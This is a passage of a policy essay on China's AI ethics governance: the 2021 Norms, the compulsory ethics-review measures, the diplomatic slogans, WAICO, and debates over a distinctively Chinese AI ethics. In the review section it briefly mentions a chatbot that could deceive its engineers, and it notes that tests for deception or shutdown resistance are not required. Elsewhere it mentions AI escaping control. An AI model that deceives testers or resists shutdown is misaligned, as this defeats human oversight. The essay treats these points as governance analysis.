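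Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS told Shen that the state was thinking seriously about long-term changes "from social alienation to existential risks", and called this "remarkably forward-looking". She may have been right about some officials, but the Norms are poor evidence of it because they contain no clause on human extinction or on machines that escape control.

China's legislature had already established a right to refuse a month before the Norms, when it passed the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021. The law lets people reject a decision that has a major effect on their interests if a company made it by automated means alone. Regulators had also published a draft of the algorithm rules that now protect delivery riders' pay and rest. According to a 2026 overview by the law firm Han Kun, these rules also require companies to let users turn off personalized recommendations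 and to explain the basic logic behind them. The committee was therefore stating in general terms what lawmakers were already doing.

Courts could protect a person's refusal to use an AI system even without an ethics code. In 2019 a visitor sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that had introduced facial recognition at its gates, and MERICS reports that he won.

Such a victory is much less likely against the state. A commuter can refuse a shopping app but not a police camera. MERICS found that China's emerging data laws restricted companies while leaving the government almost free to collect data for public security. Article 7 of the Norms forbids officials who manage AI to misuse their power, but it does not provide a channel for complaints.

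MERICS published its report three months before the Norms and concluded that a large gap remained between principles and practice. It found that the gap was not unique to China but was especially pronounced there because the Party relies on AI to govern. It cited Megvii's ethics committee, which was supposed to oversee the company's AI principles, as an example of corporate self-regulation. One foreign expert the company listed as a member said he had never joined.

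### From the Norms to compulsory review

Gal found a more promising method in a third 2019 document, a draft pledge for the AI industry. It called for ethics reviews and mechanisms to supervise companies, which Gal considered much stronger than the usual statement of values. The government later made such reviews compulsory.

It did this in three steps. In March 2022 the offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued general guidance, translated by CSET as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). In 2023 ten bodies, including a military committee, issued rules for all fields of science. According to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), organizations whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up a review committee to check that algorithms are controllable,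 though the rules do not explain how.

On 3 April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other agencies announced measures specifically for AI that supplied some of the explanation. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates them in full. Under controllability and trustworthiness, a committee has to consider whether the system can withstand extreme situations and interference, whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies.

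The measures closely resemble the Norms. Five of the six areas that the committees review correspond to basic requirements in the Norms: well-being, fairness, controllability, accountability and privacy. The sixth, transparency, replaces ethical literacy. Both documents begin with the aim of promoting "fairness, justice, harmony" and safety, in the same order. But the measures cite the science law and the rules of 2022 and 2023 as their basis and do not mention the Norms. The committee's vocabulary seems to have influenced the regulators, although its Norms gave them no legal authority.

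The binding text drops human-machine harmony. The general word "harmony" appears once, in the opening article, and reviewers do not have to assess it. The text instead presents closeness between people and machines as a possible danger. Its list of projects that need an additional check by outside experts includes "human–machine integration systems" that strongly affect behavior, emotions or health.

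The right to stop AI is also narrower than in the Norms, but it identifies who may act. Humans no longer have a general right to suspend any system. Instead, users should be able to intervene, and the committee may suspend or end the developer's project. The review questions omit the rights to refuse and to leave, although the 2026 rules on AI companions require providers to let users leave when they ask.

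### What a developer must now do

A company in Hangzhou developing software to set insulin doses for hospital patients would need an ethics committee with experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law, or would have to pay an approved service center to review the project. The project leader would submit the research plan, data sources, an explanation of the algorithm, the intended users, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members would meet to discuss these, and they would have to consider whether a nurse could override a dose. They would normally have 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes.

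Highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health are on the list for outside checks. If the software falls into this category, the committee's approval is only preliminary. The provincial authorities then convene a panel of experts, who have another 30 days to review the project, so the whole process could take about two months. The committee then makes the final decision and reviews the project at least every six months. If the company later wanted the software to inject insulin without a nurse's approval, the company would have to apply again because the risk would change considerably.

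This goes well beyond asking for AI to be controllable. It also applies during research, so a committee could stop a dangerous project before it reached any patient. But the first reviewers work for the company or for a center it has hired. The measures require the company to protect its committee's independence, and the Megvii case gives inspectors reason to ask members whether they actually attend meetings.

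A developer can skip the outside check if its system is already subject to registration or approval under other AI rules and ethics is part of that process. The industry ministry describes this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. It could apply to some widely used chatbots, which their providers already have to register.

The list does not mention AGI or superintelligence, though a general-purpose model might fall under its category for systems that can influence public opinion. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the 2025 draft, summarizes the purpose of the reviews as protecting both human lives and the Party-led social order. A chatbot that never criticized the Party could therefore seem well controlled in one respect but still be able to deceive the engineers who tested it. A careful committee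 could demand tests for deception or resistance to shutdown as part of reviewing controllability, but the measures do not require them.

Unlike the Norms, the measures provide for punishment, but only under other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, personal information and science. The science law, for example, allows authorities to recover public funding and confiscate illegal gains. A company that skipped a review could be penalized only if one of these laws covered what it had done.

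It is too early to know how strictly officials will apply the measures. In May 2026 the ministry began a pilot program in regions with national AI zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence, not loss of control, as examples of the risks that prompted it. The Beijing News reported that in August the ministry was still organizing trial reviews in several cities.

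Liability for accidents may give developers another reason to leave people in control. The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI cases in autumn 2026. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, providers of generative AI software are liable only if they are at fault, but under the official commentary, the more autonomous the software is, the more care they owe relative to users. If courts apply the same reasoning to the insulin software, the company will bear more responsibility for an overdose if it has removed the nurse's power to refuse the dose.

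## "People-centered", "AI for good" and "shared future" as governance slogans

The ethics reviews required of companies in China don't apply abroad. Chinese leaders promote their approach to AI internationally mainly with three phrases: "people-centered" AI, "AI for good", and a "community of shared future" for humanity. All three phrases predate China's AI diplomacy, and their earlier uses help explain how much they commit anyone to.

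### Two expressions behind "people-centered"

*Yiren weiben* means taking people (*ren*) as the basis. In the *Guanzi*, an ancient collection of writings on statecraft, it is advice for a ruler who wants supremacy over his neighbours, because a state is secure when its people are in good order. The Party's Central Committee adopted the phrase in October 2003, early in Hu Jintao's leadership. Officials had long won promotion mainly by raising output, and under the new slogan they were also expected to consider health, schooling and polluted rivers.

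Xi Jinping more often uses *yi renmin wei zhongxin* ("centering on the people"), which the Central Committee made a principle of development in October 2015. *Renmin* ("the people") is a political body, as in "People's Republic", and a human being can be outside it. Mao said in 1957 that, while China was building socialism, the people were the classes and groups that supported the project, and those who resisted it were the people's enemies.

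Both expressions are translated into English as "people-centered", which hides a difference that can matter for AI. Suppose a county's cameras recognize a woman at the railway station who has already gone to Beijing three times to complain about the demolition of her house, and the police take her off the train. If the system has to serve human beings, that includes her, but if it has to serve the people, officials can answer that most of them want stability and that she is disturbing it.

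The two phrases overlap in meaning. In 2004 Hu explained *yiren weiben*, the phrase about human beings, as starting from the fundamental interests of the masses, which again refers to the people as a political body. But drafters seem to choose between the phrases by audience. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China addressed to other governments in October 2023, uses *yiren weiben*, as do the 2021 Norms. The State Council's domestic AI plan of August 2025 uses the phrase about the people.

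### From a company's motto to "for good and for all"

*Xiangshan* means "toward goodness". Mencius thought that human nature tends toward goodness as water flows downhill, and the official phrase *zhineng xiangshan* literally describes intelligence that does the same. In that literal sense, it would express Zeng Yi's hope for machines with moral dispositions of their own, but officials normally use it to tell people what they should build and use AI for.

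Business popularized the word *xiangshan*, "for good", before diplomats did. Tencent, which makes the messaging app WeChat and many popular games, made *keji xiangshan*, "tech for good", part of its mission in 2019. Two years earlier, amid state media criticism of its most popular mobile game, it had limited children under twelve to an hour of play a day. The limit reduced playing time somewhat and did not depend on the motto.

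The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has held a summit called "AI for Good" since 2017, so foreign delegates have no reason to find the phrase strange when a Chinese diplomat uses it. Chinese diplomats now often add *puhui*, "for all", a word that Chinese officials also use for "inclusive finance", meaning loans and accounts for people whom banks neglect. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, used both phrases in November 2026 when he invited more countries to join China's new AI organization. "For all" is more definite than "for good", because one can count who has access to AI, whereas every government thinks its own purposes are good.

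### From the Taiwan Strait to AI

In 2007 Hu Jintao told a Party congress that people on the mainland and in Taiwan were a "community of common destiny" connected by blood. The next congress, in 2012, extended the idea to all humanity. Xi Jinping made it a central phrase of his foreign policy and applied it to the internet in 2015, and it was added to the state constitution in 2018. During this period, English versions changed from "common destiny" to "shared future".

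The 2023 Initiative, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, applied the phrase "community of shared future" to AI. Its opening states that AI governance bears on the fate of all humanity and that countries should promote building such a community.

"Shared future" could change a judgment of risk more than the other two slogans, because it contains a factual claim. If an AI system that escaped from a laboratory in one country could harm everyone, governments would have a reason to let one another inspect their laboratories. Chinese diplomats have not drawn that conclusion. The Initiative combines shared fate with respect for national sovereignty, and gives more weight to stopping countries from using AI to interfere in one another's affairs.

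By July 2026 the phrase had become less prominent. It does not appear in the official English summary of Xi's speech that month or in the statement from the conference where he spoke. Both use "brighter future" instead, which sounds similar but does not imply that an accident in one country is a problem for every country.

### What the documents commit anyone to

The 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan followed the Initiative in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks there, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The next year's conference included Xi's speech, a statement by the conference chair and the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

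| Document | Slogans | Main commitments | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | All three | Equal weight for development and security; testing by level of risk; equal rights to develop AI | "All countries", without penalties |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | For good and for the people | Infrastructure, data, standards, risk testing, training | Governments and others, voluntarily |
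| Xi's speech, July 2026 | "people-centered"; "for the positive and for good" | 5,000 training opportunities; cooperation centers; weather warnings for 30 countries | China, within five years |
| Chair's Statement, July 2026 | "people-centered approach"; "AI for good" | "necessary guardrails" on language models; limits on agents; help for poorer countries | Companies and governments, which "should" |
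| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | "people-centered principle" | Training, matching supply with demand, coordinating rules | Member states |

Only Xi's promises include a number, a deadline and a party responsible for delivery. According to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), he offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. He also promised to set up AI application centers with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and to provide 30 countries with MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system.

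These gifts are modest. If 130 developing countries shared the 5,000 places equally, each would get about 38, or seven or eight a year. That could be enough people to staff a small regulator's technical team, but not enough to supply a country's engineers. The warning system may matter more, because fishermen who learn of a cyclone half a day earlier can bring their boats in.

The Chair's Statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) makes the most specific demands on AI developers. Four of its fifteen points deal mainly with danger. They cover threats from frontier models to electricity, finance and transport, and call for AI agents to have "clearly defined decision-making authority" and a record of what they do. The statement also calls on leading companies to "advance R&D with prudence". An engineer could quite easily turn the requirements for agents into a specification.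 Prudence would be harder to specify, because a company could claim it after testing a model for either one week or six months.

### "How to get along with thinking machines?"

In a letter to the first World AI Conference, Xi called AI a development opportunity that would raise new issues in law, security, employment, ethics and governance (Thome 2026, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*). He attended in person for the first time on 17 July 2026 and opened with four questions. They concerned how to get along with thinking machines, security when algorithms take part in decisions, the ethical challenges of technology, and how AI can be for everyone when the gap between rich and poor countries keeps growing.

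The first question might suggest that humans and machines should come to terms with each other, as Zeng recommends. Xi's answer was much more one-sided. He said governments should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses so that AI is "always under human control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS interprets the speech as a vision of people collaborating with machine intelligence, provided the machines stay firmly under control.

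Arcesati also notes that Xi spoke of "loss of control" (*shikong*), his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may mean that he worries about flaws in the models as well as about how people use them. Arcesati cautions that neither the speech nor other policy signals clearly show that China's leaders fear misaligned AI in the sense that safety researchers do. She thought an essay published in *Qiushi* the day before the speech supported a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgment and power. "People-centered" would then mean more than keeping AI obedient, because people could become unable to make decisions without a machine even if it obeyed every order. Xi did not announce any measure against such dependence.

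Xi used the word "security" for two purposes, a few sentences apart. He asked governments to do more to keep AI from escaping control, and he asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. The second request means that governments should stop citing security as a reason to keep technology from China or keep Chinese technology out. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports it alongside American and European restrictions on Chinese technology. Both requests might be reasonable, but meeting the second would not make any AI system easier to control.

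### Could the OECD have written it?

If the slogans are diplomatic packaging, replacing them with another organization's wording should leave the commitments unchanged. Much of the evidence fits this view. In 2019 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles that call for "human-centred values" and AI that benefits people and the planet. China is not a member, but a month later it joined the rest of the G20 in endorsing principles drawn from them. In March 2024 it also co-sponsored an American-drafted UN General Assembly resolution that called for "human-centric" AI to support sustainable development.

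UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the 2026 conference. People's Daily's *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good* (2026) reports that he fully agreed with Xi's proposals and found them close to the UN's own aims. The Party's newspaper had a strong incentive to report agreement, but the claim is plausible because the slogans contained little for him to reject.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks because China helped write some of the UN's texts. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution, with American support, on helping countries build AI capacity. Later Chinese documents that match UN language on access for poorer countries may be repeating wording that Chinese diplomats contributed.

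The texts also differ in whose rights they recognize. The OECD's principles connect human-centred AI with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the American-drafted resolution also refers to human rights. The Chair's Statement mentions workers' rights, property rights in data and equal rights for countries, but not human rights. The woman whom the police took off the train could cite the OECD's principles if her government had endorsed them, but she would find little to cite in the Shanghai statement. She couldn't enforce either in court. A drafter who wanted to protect her rights could have included them under "people-centered", so the slogan itself didn't cause the omission.

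The stronger evidence that the slogans are packaging is that they stayed much the same from 2023 to 2026 while the warnings became more specific. The Initiative already included human control. By 2026 the official texts also covered agents and the threat frontier models pose to critical infrastructure, and Xi was talking about loss of control. In DigiChina's forum, the analyst Xiaomeng Lu attributes the change to the progress of Chinese AI. When Chinese models lagged, officials thought regulating applications was enough and treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. As the models approached the frontier, leaders had more reason to show that they shared foreign concerns. Lu leaves open whether they will act on those concerns. If Lu's explanation is right, the "people-centered" slogan didn't cause either judgment of risk, though it was compatible with both.

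### Access as a matter of safety

The rival reading is that the phrases set priorities: poorer countries should get access to AI, development is itself a kind of safety, and states are responsible for what happens in their territory. This reading would gain support if someone spent money or gave something up for one of these aims when a policy based only on profit or accident prevention would not require it.

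The evidence best supports access as the priority behind these slogans. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, lists the new organization's three work priorities: building AI capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers with countries that need AI, and supporting the UN. The list does not include testing dangerous models. The training places and weather warnings, though small in scale, also go to the countries that a focus on access would favor.

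The idea that development provides safety comes from Chinese foreign policy. At a 2014 summit in Shanghai, Xi said that for most Asian countries development is the greatest security. Applied to AI, this idea implies that being excluded from the technology is a danger. The think tank CEIAS observes that WAICO treats AI safety as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them, to prevent what Xi called "new historical injustice in AI".

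The Chinese framing changes which harms people notice. Imagine a program that detects tuberculosis on X-rays almost perfectly, never leaks a patient's data and has never misled a doctor. An engineer checking it for faults would pass it, but a health minister in Lesotho, where tuberculosis is common, would still see a serious problem if no clinic there could afford it. The Chinese framing counts that problem as part of AI governance, as do many UN documents and aid agencies. The framing gives no reason to think that a powerful AI is less likely to escape control.

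Spreading AI can increase other dangers. China has relied on open models, which anyone can download and run, to bring AI to countries that cannot pay American prices. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, points out that releasing such models becomes riskier as they become more powerful. If a model turns out to help people attack hospitals, a company can withdraw it if it is hosted, but cannot recall it from thousands of private computers. In Shanghai, Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open source, but Arcesati notes reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some open models. It is unclear whether officials are worried about safety or losing technology to rivals. A restriction would put "for good" and "for all" in conflict, and neither slogan contains a rule for choosing between them.

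### What the new organization can do

State responsibility has the least evidence, and WAICO is the test case. When Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, Chinese officials called it a "useful supplement" to the UN, which would remain the main channel for AI governance, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Xi described a more ambitious role later that year at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies, where Armenpress reported him as saying that WAICO could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community".

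Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the new organization as an independent intergovernmental body that "adheres to the people-centered principle". Eight more countries soon joined, and by November there were 38 founding members. SESEC's list of the first 37 includes neither the United States nor any member of the European Union.

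The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) goes through the agreement article by article. One of its purposes is to address the risks of AI together, but the functions he lists are mostly services: a platform for supply and demand, help with training, scientific cooperation and open source. The function closest to rule-making is to "align and coordinate" members' strategies, rules and technical standards. He lists no power to inspect a laboratory, license a model or punish a state. The organization also deals only with civilian AI, so even dangerous military research is outside its remit.

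Kenya, for example, gained a seat in the organization by signing, but no right to test Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released just before the conference, or to see the company's own safety tests. If criminals used the model to help shut down a power station in Mombasa, the agreement as Magliveras describes it would give Kenya a forum in which to complain. A system of state responsibility would also have to oblige China to investigate, share its findings and perhaps pay compensation.

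Magliveras thinks WAICO could still produce binding principles later. Its Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. A meeting needs at least two-thirds of all members. If all 38 countries had ratified, a meeting would need 26 members, and 18 votes could carry a decision. A group of small states could therefore outvote China, at least on paper. A member that disliked the result could leave with a year's notice.

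Funding may affect WAICO's priorities more than votes do. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. An AI company could help fund the body that coordinates the standards its products have to meet. The Council would need to apply the rule against distortion strictly, especially while WAICO has few members and little income.

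The organization is still being set up. Its agreement enters into force after three ratifications, and the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the first on 6 November 2026. Nine days later, a commentary in *Economic Daily* presented the speed of this step as proof that China prefers action, arguing that AI governance cannot wait. The quick ratification does show that Beijing wants the organization to exist. But China gave up little by ratifying, because it had proposed the body, would host it and would not face foreign inspections under it.

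China also stands to gain from the help it offers. Schaefer sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI products. An official who learns to manage records on a Chinese model will probably order the same model again. CEIAS suggests that the members may also become a standing group of supporters for China's positions at the UN. The concern about access can still be sincere, since a country can benefit from meeting a real need, but WAICO's training courses are poor evidence that China would still prioritize access if it conflicted with Chinese interests.

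Better evidence would be a decision that went against those interests, such as advising a member to adopt a Brazilian or American model because it suited local hospitals better. DigiChina's Johanna Costigan raises Taiwan as a harder case. Xi told the conference that AI should not undermine the diversity of civilizations or the cultural uniqueness of other nations. Taiwan is building a language model using government data, Indigenous languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to rely less on models from the mainland. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project, even though it does what Xi recommended.

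## Is there a distinctively Chinese AI ethics?

Children in Taiwan and mainland China both study Confucius and Mencius at school, but their governments do not share an AI policy. Taiwan's government is building its own language model partly to avoid depending on Beijing's. This difference challenges the claim that Chinese culture has its own AI ethics, but that claim can mean several things, some of which are consistent with the difference.

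### A separate ethics or a different emphasis?

The strong claim is that Chinese culture leads people to different conclusions about AI from others, so that they see harms others miss or accept uses others would forbid. Qing Yuan came close to this in *Qiushi* by contrasting Westerners, who start from the individual, with developing countries, which supposedly do not. Bing Song makes another version of the claim, that Chinese traditions lower the fear of AI.

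Western writers make the strong claim too. Di Toro contrasts the EU's 2019 guidelines, which give human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy", with a 2022 position paper from China's foreign ministry that mentions no such primacy. She attributes a "non-anthropocentric" outlook to the Chinese side. She also sees the influence of Mencius in the phrase "AI for good", and of Confucius in the 2021 Ethical Norms' calls for harmony and self-reflection.

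The idea that China is distinctive also has a hostile version. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) quotes Kiron Skinner, then the US State Department's director of policy planning, who in 2019 described the rivalry with China as "a fight with a really different civilization and a different ideology". Skinner was speaking about the rivalry in general, but anyone who applies her view to AI will expect little from negotiations about AI.

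A weaker claim is that people everywhere recognize roughly the same principles but rank them differently. Another is that they support the same rules for different reasons. A liberal and a Confucian might both want a companion app to let an old man leave the conversation when he asks. The liberal would want this because leaving is his choice, and the Confucian because his grandchildren are waiting for him. They would have no reason to disagree until someone proposed a rule that served only one of these purposes.

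Chinese institutions often make weaker claims about how distinctive Chinese AI ethics is. The ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence co-hosted a forum in Hangzhou that started from "universally accepted governance principles" and asked how to apply them technically and culturally, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*. Under the 2021 Norms, developers should follow shared human values, respect human rights and comply with "national or regional ethics", but the Norms don't specify which takes priority in a conflict. The 2022 position paper calls on each government to build an ethical system suited to its "national conditions". Even this phrase is broader than culture, since it includes a country's political system and level of development.

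### Which Chinese tradition?

The strong claim easily turns into cultural essentialism, which treats a culture as one fixed set of values that explains what its members think and do. This view fits the Chinese traditions poorly because their followers disagree about AI. Zeng Yi draws on Confucian harmony to argue that people and machines should adapt to each other. Daniel Bell and Wang Pei also draw on Confucianism in their book *Just Hierarchy*, but argue that machines should serve people as slaves serve a master. *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu 2023) builds a framework for AI ethics on their theory. The *Analects* can be read to support both positions, since Confucius valued friends and also expected subordinates to defer to their superiors.

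The wider public adds further disagreement. A study of posts about AI on two Chinese platforms, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found that most writers on WeChat's public accounts came from universities, the media or industry, while most on the question-and-answer site Zhihu were ordinary members of the public. A foreigner who read only WeChat might report the views of educated professionals as the Chinese view. MERICS likewise found that local governments, companies, academics and the public all influence how China governs AI, along with the central government.

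Writers also choose the classical passages that suit their aims. Di Toro's reading of the Norms is possible, but the word she translates as "self-discipline" (*zilü*) is also the ordinary Chinese term for an industry regulating itself, and the drafters could have taken it from a trade association. A writer arguing that Chinese ethics puts humans first could cite Xunzi and the Norms' own statement about human responsibility, which Di Toro also quotes. Her contrast with Europe depends on treating the foreign ministry's paper, rather than that statement, as the Chinese position.

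If a classical Chinese source supports a policy, someone could defend the policy in Chinese terms. Showing that the source led to the policy requires evidence that the drafters would have decided differently without it, such as an early draft that they changed after a Confucian objected.

### Culture as an excuse

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong worries about a more deliberate misuse of culture. His *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) describes two ways people can use culture to escape an ethical demand on AI. They can say that the local culture lacks the value in question, such as privacy, or that it has a conflicting value, such as approval of state intervention.

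An official might offer two excuses for putting facial-recognition cameras in every stairwell in a Chinese city. The first is that people there have never cared about privacy. The man who sued a Hangzhou wildlife park over its face scanners is a counterexample, as are the lawmakers who passed China's personal information law. The second is that residents do care about privacy but are glad to have the state look after them. That may be true of most residents, but it does not justify tracking one who objects. In both cases, officials replace the question of what they may do with a question about what residents are like, then answer it on the residents' behalf.

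Several Asian governments used similar arguments in the 1990s, appealing to "Asian values" to resist criticism of their human rights records. *Asian Values and the Universality of Human Rights* (Li 2004) includes among their claims that rights are a matter of national sovereignty. China's government took that position in a 1991 white paper. The sovereignty claim doesn't depend on culture, since a state could make it even if its citizens valued privacy highly. Governments that also appeal to shared values can therefore still invoke sovereignty when their own citizens turn out not to share those values.

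Governments cite culture to excuse some practices more than others. The Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) observes that governments accused of arbitrary killing or slavery usually deny it and seldom defend it as a custom. They appeal to culture when there is less agreement about the right in question, and even then the dispute is often about priorities. If AI follows the same pattern, we should expect governments to cite culture in defense of surveillance and censorship, but not in defense of letting a chatbot help with a poison attack.

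Outsiders can use the excuse too. An American executive who believes the Chinese don't care about safety has a reason not to slow down, and doesn't have to check whether that belief is true.

A common response to cultural excuses is to base AI governance on human rights, which are supposed to apply everywhere. Wong argues that a human rights approach is incomplete without cultural values, for both philosophical and practical reasons. In practice, a data protection officer in a small town will have more success with a rule if residents can connect it with something they already believe about decent behaviour.

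### Misunderstanding and disagreement

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, including Zeng Yi, think that misunderstanding damages trust more than people suppose, and that fundamental disagreement damages it less. Their paper grew out of a July 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan.

Many foreigners misunderstand China's social credit system, which was a web of separate schemes rather than a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. Financial institutions issued most of the scores, and many of the system's measures targeted fraud and corruption in local government. In November 2019, China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for failing to protect personal data, although foreigners often assume that China neglects privacy. Chinese participants at the workshop admitted that they had wrongly treated the West as if it were all America and overlooked Europe's different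 privacy laws.

Some of these mistakes last longer among English-speaking AI researchers because few of them read Chinese, while their Chinese colleagues usually read English. For example, widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been off by a factor of ten. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues therefore recommend translating important documents and exchanging researchers, which would cost very little compared with an arms race.

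ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also argue that people can agree on practical rules without agreeing on philosophy. The philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Charles Taylor, also a philosopher, applied the idea to human rights, which Buddhists can support even though they give the individual a much less special place in the universe than most Western philosophers do. Wong objected in 2009 that such norms may become too thin to have any ethical content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is sturdier if several traditions support it independently.

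Both can be right, depending on how specific the norm is. "AI must be controllable" is thin in Wong's sense, since it can refer to a nurse's power to override a machine or to a chatbot's loyalty to the Party. A rule that developers must record every action an AI agent takes and keep the records for six months leaves much less room for interpretation, and a Confucian, a Marxist and a Kantian could all accept it.

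Better understanding would not remove every obstacle, since two governments can understand each other perfectly and still both want the stronger army. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements remain over the relations between individual, society and state, and over how closely civilian and military work should mix. These are partly disagreements about political power, and a good translation may make them clearer without resolving them.

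### Are the usual principles neutral?

A defender of cultural difference can reply that critics compare China with a list of principles, such as autonomy, privacy and transparency, and treat the list as neutral when it reflects their own culture. Wong himself, quoted in ArtsJournal's *Can The Artificial Intelligence Field Learn From Non-Western Philosophies?*, complains of "a domination of Western philosophy" in AI ethics. *Whose responsibility?*, a review of African scholarship, reports the same complaint from writers who object to the absence of ideas such as *ubuntu*, which emphasizes people's connections with one another. They blame the omission on who sets the standards and who gets consulted. Di Toro points out that in 2020 the European Commission openly called for AI "based on European rules and values".

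The history is right, but an idea's origin doesn't determine where it applies. Algebra takes its name from an Arabic book, for example, but its equations work equally well everywhere. The reply is stronger when it identifies something the usual list misses, such as how the Shenzhen son failed the mother he left with a robot.

That example supports a weaker conclusion than the defender wants. A daughter in Stockholm might recognize the son's failing at once, while some Chinese scholars think a robot can fulfil most of a child's duties. Filial piety then looks like a Chinese contribution to a shared AI ethics rather than part of a separate one. Yuk Hui's pluralism goes further, since he wants different technologies and not just additions to a common list.

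### What the documents show

In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne compared Chinese and EU ethics guidelines. They found that the two share many principles, including fairness, robustness and transparency, but take different approaches. The EU guidelines require that AI "must be fair", while the Chinese ones call for eliminating prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible". The EU guidelines also require transparent processes, while the Chinese ones call on developers to "continuously improve transparency". Fung and Etienne think the European drafters tried to reassure sceptical users by defining what AI must not do, whereas the Chinese drafters suggested directions for development.

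This kind of close reading can establish how the drafters wrote, but not why. The gentler wording seems to depend more on the type of document and when officials wrote it than on Chinese culture. If culture were the source, later Chinese rules would be expected to use similar wording, but the 2026 rules on AI companions flatly forbid providers to make replacing social contact a goal. "As much as possible" may also be more honest, since nobody knows how to remove all bias from a large model.

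*The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) explains China's policy mostly through politics. It describes the government's 2017 AI plan as a "wish list" from which companies and local governments choose. Provincial leaders serve short terms and win promotion largely through economic performance, so they have good reason to back AI projects quickly. Tianjin set up a $5 billion AI fund at about the time the plan appeared. Ambitious officials would respond to these incentives whether their upbringing was Confucian or Christian.

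The same plan called for China to have initial ethical norms by 2020, to write ethical standards into law by 2025, and to become a leading force in defining them internationally. A recognizably Chinese AI ethics was therefore useful to the government before anyone had worked out its content. In a later comparison with the EU, Roberts and several co-authors found that China gave priority to innovation and, more recently, "common prosperity", while the EU emphasized fundamental rights. This supports the claim that their emphases differ, but two governments with such different constitutions might differ in this way regardless of their philosophical traditions.

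Emmie Hine and Luciano Floridi compared American and Chinese policy documents in 2022, partly with software that analyses language. They thought each country's history had influenced its view of technology, but they objected to describing the differences as a clash of civilizations and saw room for dialogue. Their American sample covered the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations. A country's official position on AI can change with an election, much faster than its culture changes.

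Academic papers are a better guide than government documents to what Chinese ethicists think. Zhu's systematic review of the Chinese literature, *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022), found that Chinese scholars' near-term concerns largely matched those in international guidelines. They differed more on long-term questions, where Zhu thought the cultural context needed more study. The scholars also tended to prefer binding regulation to voluntary guidelines, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the soft wording of 2019 expressed a Chinese preference. But academics in China know which subjects are sensitive, so a review of their publications will undercount criticism of the state.

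### What people want from AI

Surveys bypass official language by asking ordinary people. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the strong claim the most support. It draws on a theory in cultural psychology that people with an "independent" model of the self see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while people with an "interdependent" model see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjust to them. Ge and colleagues predicted that the first group would want to control AI and the second would want to connect with it.

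The researchers surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China. Each participant read about one of six imaginary systems, such as an AI that manages a home or protects wildlife, and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control the system and to feel connected with it. Participants also made nine choices between a more passive and a more active AI. The researchers scored the passive option 1 and the active option 2, then averaged the scores.

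| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Variation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
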